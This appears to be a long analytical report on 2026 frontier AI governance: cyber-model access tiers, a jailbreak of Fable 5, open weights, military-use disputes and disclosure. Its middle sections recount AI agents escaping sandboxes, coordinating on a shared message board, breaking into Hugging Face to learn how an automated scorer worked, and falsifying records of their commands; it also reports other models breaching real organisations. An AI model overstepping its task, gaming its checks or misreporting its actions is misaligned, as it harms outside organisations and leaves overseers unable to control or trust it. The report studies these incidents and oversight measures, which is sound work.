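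| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | No access | Access through Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Astra with standard safeguards | Full cyber abilities, at first for a small group of testers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Fable 5.1, which may find flaws but not write exploits | Mythos 5.1, so far for US organisations only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Stricter cyber limits than GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals through Daybreak Red |

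Anthropic began with the most cautious option, giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners who would use it for defence. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits for some, with some runs costing under $50, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic judged its classifiers strong enough to put a model of that class on general sale as Fable 5. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, 9to5Google reported.

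OpenAI runs its vetted access through a programme called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking patches, and it removes the screening system around a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specially for security research. The company verifies users' identities, monitors their use and makes them sign legal attestations. Since September, it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

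OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, OpenAI's models completed in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer screening. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Since removing the screening made almost no difference to Sol, the model's own refusal training must have blocked nearly all of these direct requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber lacks most of those refusals, so protection depends on OpenAI choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

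OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after announcing that it had delayed Astra over its cyber abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that both decisions followed the same Preparedness Framework, which covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High and Astra possibly Critical, so the decisions were consistent. But a model that refuses 5 per cent of dangerous requests could do more damage if misused than a more capable one that refuses nearly all of them. The framework leaves that comparison to OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards.

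A good argument for taking the risk is that attackers will get capable models eventually, and defenders need time to find and repair flaws first. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Google fixed it. Defenders have also complained that the leading models refuse their requests too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

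It is hard to decide which defenders to trust. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers with full cyber access to Astra included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue. But according to the programme's help page, which OpenAI has updated since the release of GPT-6.2, Blue users get standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red, and individuals can't apply for it. An independent researcher might find a serious flaw in widely used software as readily as a large firm would, but has no ordinary way to get access to the best tools.

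Anthropic relaxed its public limits that September, while OpenAI tightened its own in November. Their assessments of their models may explain some of the difference. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its cyber risk categories, while OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating. In OpenAI's test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

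Labs also differ in which requests they restrict. Anthropic lets everyone look for security flaws but sends requests for exploits to a weaker model. This suits defenders, who have to find every flaw and can often fix one without exploiting it. An attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit with another tool, so the rule protects best against flaws that are hard to exploit.

### Why the US government had Fable 5 suspended

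Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

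The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a safety margin. It also argued that withdrawing a product over a finding like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the rule to everyone.

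On the available evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this jailbreak, but it ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its reasons. A regulator could reasonably worry that a model with one known weakness has others. Anthropic had predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Under the terms reported by Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

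Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. The settlement therefore left users with a stricter safeguard against something that, according to Anthropic, many other models would do anyway.

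The episode showed that there is no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and it would be applied to these companies' own models. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A government that cared mainly about foreign access to the most capable models might weigh the criteria differently.

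### Why open weights divide the labs

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because people used it through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. No order could withdraw a model with open weights that way. Classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks are systems that a company runs around a model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training comes with the weights, but whoever holds them can train it away in private. If the developer later finds a problem, it can publish a safer version, but it can't replace the copies people already have.

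The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's July 2025 framework lists sanctions screening, blocking certain countries and releasing a model in stages among its possible protections. These can delay or limit the first downloads, but they don't stop users from passing copies to one another. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo. That probably works better for specialised biology than for hacking, since a model that is good at programming already has much of what hacking requires.

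The strongest arguments for open weights concern defence and outside scrutiny. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to hold off smaller attackers. The Daybreak rules give this some support. A security researcher who can't get access to Daybreak Red can run an open model on a private machine, with no refusals to work around and no conversations stored by the developer. Academics can also study an open model's internal workings without a company's permission.

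Open models also help companies compete. They let customers avoid depending on a few American companies, which is part of Mistral's appeal in Europe. They let Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba reach foreign customers who wouldn't send data to servers in China. Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips people need to run them. These commercial interests don't make the arguments for open models wrong, just as Anthropic's and OpenAI's interest in selling access doesn't make their arguments wrong.

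The marginal-risk argument is that an open model does little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report give this some support, because one of the models that reproduced the findings was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Withholding a model no better than Kimi would not have kept those particular abilities from anyone.

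However, the baseline rises with every release. If each new open model were 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet ten releases would raise the danger by 63 per cent. Developers also have to compare a new model with models that attackers can use. A closed model that refuses a request, or reports the account, doesn't provide the same help as an open one with equal ability. Anterola and colleagues reflected this by assuming that open release doubles the added harm from public access.

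OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released its own open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. They then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous ability.

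The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

This is a much better test for an open model than counting its refusals, because it assumes that someone will remove them. It also leads to a demanding rule that a developer may publish weights only when the most dangerous version it can make stays below its threshold. Under that rule, a model like Astra could not be open until the threshold changed or the world became much better defended. One weakness of the test is that OpenAI could use only the methods and tools of 2025. As Goemans and colleagues argue, people find ways to get more capability from a model after release, and the developer of an open model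 can't respond by tightening access.

Meta has become more selective. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. It still released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026, and on the same day he called for lower US barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported. Meta has a framework against which outsiders can check such a decision, but the Future of Life Institute could find no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or the Chinese developer Z.ai. The institute's low grades for these companies partly reflect how little they publish. But without a stated rule, outsiders can't tell what ability, if any, would lead them to keep a model closed.

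### Who decides what counts as misuse

Safeguards also depend on agreement about which uses are wrong. Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) disagreed about this. The department wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, but Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use by 2026.

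OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract permits "all lawful purposes" and refers to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept control of its technical safeguards, offered its models only through the cloud and arranged for staff with security clearance to take part. xAI had reportedly accepted a lawful-use standard as well. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out certain uses even if the law allowed them, while OpenAI relied more on the law and on its ability to run the safeguards itself.

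Contracts and technical limits both have gaps. A contract protects people only if the company can find out how the customer uses the model. The institute reports that when journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Technical limits work during use, without anyone having to report a breach. But a model often can't distinguish whether a request to analyse a location is for an exercise, a rescue or an attack, and its developer may be able to monitor little of its classified use.

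In March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude. Two courts then reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

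In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, holding that this law covers a supplier who means no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on an instance when Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and partly on Anthropic's view that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a live operation.

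The fear of a false refusal has some basis, since one on a battlefield could do far more harm than one in an office. But the court treated the safeguards themselves as the danger. It concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the decision stands, a company that builds limits into a model could lose its military customers for doing so, even if the same limits protect the public.

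## How should labs guard against actions nobody asked for?

Safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers and identity checks, are designed for cases where the danger comes from a user. They do little when a user makes a harmless request and the model does something harmful while carrying it out, such as breaking into another company's computers to improve its score on a test.

This danger also begins earlier than misuse by outsiders, who usually can't get access to a model until its release. A model can overstep as soon as its developer gives it tools and a task, which happens throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, including any cheating that nobody noticed.

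Models also tend to run with fewer safeguards inside a company than outside it. Testers turn off classifiers to measure a model's full ability, and researchers may use a version that the company never plans to sell. For models below its Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards only before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check before release would never have applied to it.

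### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing that prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, meaning each copy could use tools and take many steps without human direction. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with its classifiers for risky cyber activity turned off.

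In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs months earlier, in May. Agents that lacked a file they needed had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. The company then had several chances to step in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time |
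| 27 June | Searched the research network | Staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software service, having already taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July |

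Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reconstructed the last of these episodes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board on 8 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Greenblatt (2026) later attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the prototype.

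Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. This led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

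The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

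OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. A company can deal with the theft of answers by hiding them better. A model that tries to manipulate its judge is harder to guard against, because developers rely on automated judges to train and test models.

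The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought the board's research would be useful and because they were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one refused, and wrote that this was malicious activity it should avoid.

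Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The cases the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests, and the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Still, the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. A company that uses such transcripts to find out what went wrong has reason to worry about even a few false ones.

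The investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. They had no access to the prototype and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these limits, and one argued against calling such a review independent. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. Their account of that week seems reliable, but they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how common it was.

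### What OpenAI blamed and what it changed

OpenAI partly blamed its training. It found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by copying answers they were not supposed to see, and had sometimes taken control of the computer they were working on to get round a missing function. Both behaviours became more common over the training runs that contributed to the prototype. Sharing data with other agents without permission also rose sharply.

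The test's design made the problem worse. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. These make up 22 per cent of the set, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way out of its sandbox, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more time than its customers' models get. It had also connected the sandboxes to a shared service, which let supposedly separate agents communicate.

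OpenAI called all this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is only partly convincing. The exact combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own timeline shows agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet from May onwards. The company also acknowledges that it can't ensure every problem in a large training run has a proper solution, so impossible tasks are hard to avoid.

OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its products would have prevented much of the harm. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software that customers' models run with cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good news for customers, but OpenAI designed the experiment after the event. A hundredfold reduction would also still have left seven of the 700 attacking agents, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

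Since then OpenAI has put two independent layers of network controls around its riskiest research. It has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests, and now discourages unsafe behaviour in more of its training. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in October OpenAI described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including some where agents tried to disable the monitors. It also paused some training while it made changes.

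Perhaps the most useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have ended the test, because staff had confirmed that the agents were using an improvised message board. On 5 July, staff also found that agents had taken over an internal service. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing, and within about a day the agents had found another way out.

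OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to prevent it, but only if staff had stopped the tests, which they chose not to do after the alert of 27 June. A strict stopping rule will interrupt harmless experiments and wake people up unnecessarily. A company can reduce these false alarms by improving its monitors. It should be more reluctant to relax the rule when a deadline approaches, because staff will then find it easiest to decide that a test can continue.

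### Whether OpenAI was an exception

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A misconfigured test explains how a model could reach a real organisation, but why the model carried on once it was there depends on the model as well as the test.

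METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would try to establish what drove the model's behaviour and how training produced it. The August review of the Hugging Face attack was not allowed to cover either question.

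Most safety frameworks are built around what a model is able to do. A developer can keep every promise in such a framework while its agents repeatedly escape their sandboxes, if the model stays below the capability thresholds or the developer believes that it does. Treating an escape itself as a trigger for safety measures would be an improvement. For example, a company might commit to stopping all similar tests after any unauthorised access to the internet, whatever the model's capability rating. This commitment wouldn't depend on the developer correctly estimating how capable its model is.

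### What a rate of simulated attacks can show

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra for actions nobody had requested. In 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off, Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Nobody had asked either model for an attack, and the targets were outside the task, The Next Web reported in September.

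Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack under the same conditions. This is strong evidence against assuming that newer models will overstep less. It also shows that Astra's training did not reliably keep it within its task when the classifiers were off, as they often are during a company's own tests.

The institute's 29 per cent figure comes from a scenario in which an attack was possible and might help with the task. Most people's requests offer no such opportunity, and the models customers use have further safeguards, so the figure does not measure how often Astra attacks someone in ordinary sessions. Evaluation awareness could also have affected the result in either direction, because a model that recognises a simulation might behave better than usual or might treat an attack as harmless.

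Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination. Suppose both models began an attack in 30 per cent of runs. If Sol finished about a fifth of its attacks and Astra finished nearly all of them, the results would be almost exactly those the institute reported, even though the two models were equally inclined to overstep. The distinction makes little difference to the victim of an attack, but it matters a good deal to the developer, because better training might change a model's inclinations, while a more skilled model needs stronger containment. Testers should therefore report how often a model starts an attack as well as how often it succeeds.

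### Good judgement or a chain of command

Containment limits what a model can reach. Developers also try to influence what the model does with that access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing the behaviour they want.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mostly on Claude's judgement. It explains the company's reasons at length in the hope that Claude will apply them sensibly in situations nobody foresaw. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's basic rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's. Text a model finds while working, such as a web page or a file, has no authority by default.

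The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in each approach. A chain of command deals well with the message board, because a note from another agent is not an instruction the model has to follow, but it helps less when no instruction covers the situation. An agent told to find the flag may have no instruction about what to do if the task is impossible. Good judgement should fill that gap, and the constitution tells Claude that reporting failure is better than getting round a safeguard. But judgement can also go wrong under pressure from others. The agents at OpenAI reasoned their way into the attack partly by considering how much it would help their peers.

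In practice, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution overlap. Under the Model Spec, models should also respect the scope of their task and avoid harmful side effects, and the constitution also distinguishes between instructions from Anthropic, businesses and users. The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favour either approach, since models from both companies broke into real organisations. The behaviour a company rewards in training may matter more than the rules it writes. OpenAI's prototype had been rewarded for cheating in training, so a rule against cheating had to counteract a habit that training had already strengthened.

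Outsiders also have little say in what these documents contain. Anthropic once worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to consult about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the company alone decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could eventually contribute, but said in February 2026 that he wouldn't involve them yet because legislation is too slow.

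### The November dispute over human control

In November 2026, the heads of the labs began to argue about how much authority people should give AI. Altman had already said onstage that "people should run the future, not AI", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (September 2026). In early November he called a cure for cancer that took away people's agency and control "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes both November remarks.

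Neither man named Anthropic. Mills (2026) made the connection in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report published on 25 November. Her sources described a common view inside Anthropic that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems once those systems make them better than people do. She also cited an old Anthropic product slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

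Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between governing people, which he thought should remain subject to democratic processes even if AI could do it more efficiently, and carrying out particular tasks. He argued that letting AI drive cars, design drugs or write software without supervision could save many lives, but he would still set some limits on tasks. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he was wary of AI that builds its own successors, of automation that puts people out of work too quickly, and of relying too heavily on AI for safety research.

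Most of his earlier remarks fit this distinction. In February he told the *New York Times* that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. People make much the same argument for self-driving cars, though his remark sounds alarming. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them. That would be a large change in who directs whom, but in laboratories rather than in government.

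Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes one possible economy that is harder to fit into either category. In it, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He suggested that the systems might derive their decisions from human values, but deciding who gets what is still a large part of governing. Autonomous weapons also fall between the two categories. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need them if their adversaries use them first, but a decision to kill someone is more than a technical task, even when a government has authorised the weapon.

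Amodei accused other executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human control without building their products any differently, though he said Anthropic automates tasks in much the same way. The events of July support him. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with so little supervision that about 700 of them attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI realised. OpenAI had set up more agents than it could watch and had resumed testing after fixing only the flaws it knew about, without anyone there choosing to hand control to AI.

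Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a similar problem with AI research. He wrote in November that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Yet Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. These statements are compatible as long as people still direct and understand the work, but Amodei did not say how much human involvement would be enough.

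The three men disagree less on the central question than the headlines suggested. None of them publicly wants AI to govern, and all of their companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. They seem to differ in emphasis on what should happen when AI makes better decisions than people. Altman treats keeping control as worth a great sacrifice, even giving up a cure for cancer in his example. Amodei gives more weight to the lives that better decisions could save, although he too has said that people should stay in charge in many cases where they would decide worse. Someone would have to ask each of them which cases those are to find out how much they disagree.

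## What should a lab have to disclose?

The heads of the leading labs say that people should stay in charge of AI. Outsiders can hold a lab to that only if they know what its models do and how the lab responds when a model misbehaves. Until recently, each lab decided for itself what to disclose.

### What each disclosure lets an outsider check

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, published everything it could. Outsiders could use its frontier safety framework to check whether it had followed its own rules. Its system card (the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with a model) would give the results of its trial with volunteers. An expert would also need the test methods to judge how reliable those results are. If the volunteers had only an hour, for example, Heron could help people more than the trial suggests.

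A behaviour specification, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, helps users tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice. System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation, can explain odd behaviour, but only if the company publishes all of them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. xAI later blamed a set of prompts missing from those it had published, as Willison (2025) noted.

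Incident reports show outsiders what the safeguards failed to stop. Information about internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, covers the period before release, when outsiders can't observe the model. A company could also disclose dissent by its staff. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of frameworks, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and employees can read summaries of that advice. The public has no similar way to find out that the leaders rejected it.

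The table below compares five labs on evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | System prompts | Behaviour specification | Whistleblowing policy | How outside tests relate to internal use | Answers to the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Published | Not disclosed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not published | Published | Published | Disclosed | Yes |
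| Google DeepMind | Not published | Not published | Some details | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Meta | Not published | Not published | Some details | Not disclosed | Yes |
| xAI | Some published | Not published | Not published | Not disclosed | No |

Asked about internal use, OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute told it to assess the risks of such use earlier. The other four companies did not answer the question and so avoided this criticism, though they may do the same or worse.

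System cards differ just as much. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported internal and outside tests in each of its three risk areas, and what its advisory group concluded from them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic explained why it thought a full assessment was unnecessary. xAI wrote that the main purpose of its Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful, which makes the card closer to a product guide. In its Grok 4.6 card, though, xAI specified that its results came from the final version that customers use unless otherwise noted. This matters because tests of an earlier version may not apply to the one on sale. Meta's card for Llama 4 was brief, and so was Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

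### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to report on every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. In Seoul in 2024, Google also promised to report its models' abilities and risks publicly.

Google explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. But TIME reported that Google had already given the model to all of Gemini's free users, hundreds of millions of people. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a 17-page document with specific test results on 28 April. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The results gave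 no reason to withdraw the model, but outsiders could not know that for almost five weeks.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after release. Testers can still find problems then, but too late to affect the decision to release the model.

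The lawmakers' definition of deployment seems right, since a model that anyone can use is open to misuse whatever its maker calls it. OpenAI had interpreted its own duties loosely in a similar way. It published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the research tool, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it argued was "not a frontier model". The argument has some merit because OpenAI did have stronger models, but accepting it would let the company decide which models need a report.

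xAI went further when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in an hour-long demonstration that Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes. It published no safety report at all. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that such reports were customary even at DeepSeek, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

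xAI didn't respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounts. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It seems to have attracted little notice, because TIME reported nine days later that xAI had yet to release any report.

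Marks and Barak both worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak's employer had released GPT-4.1 without a report a few months earlier. Their complaint was still fair, because Hendrycks's assurance that tests had taken place answered none of Marks's questions, and nobody outside xAI could answer them.

### Why Australia waited 84 days

By 2026 the argument had moved from test results to incidents. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent in an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI emailed the notice to an inbox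 for security tips from the public.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" between discovery and notification, a gap the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese said Altman conceded that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here". The government also lost time, as the agency that runs Medicare first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and the prime minister's office heard after nine days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

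Most of the 84 days probably passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. The four weeks after 12 August are harder to excuse, because the company could have warned the agency privately while continuing its own investigation.

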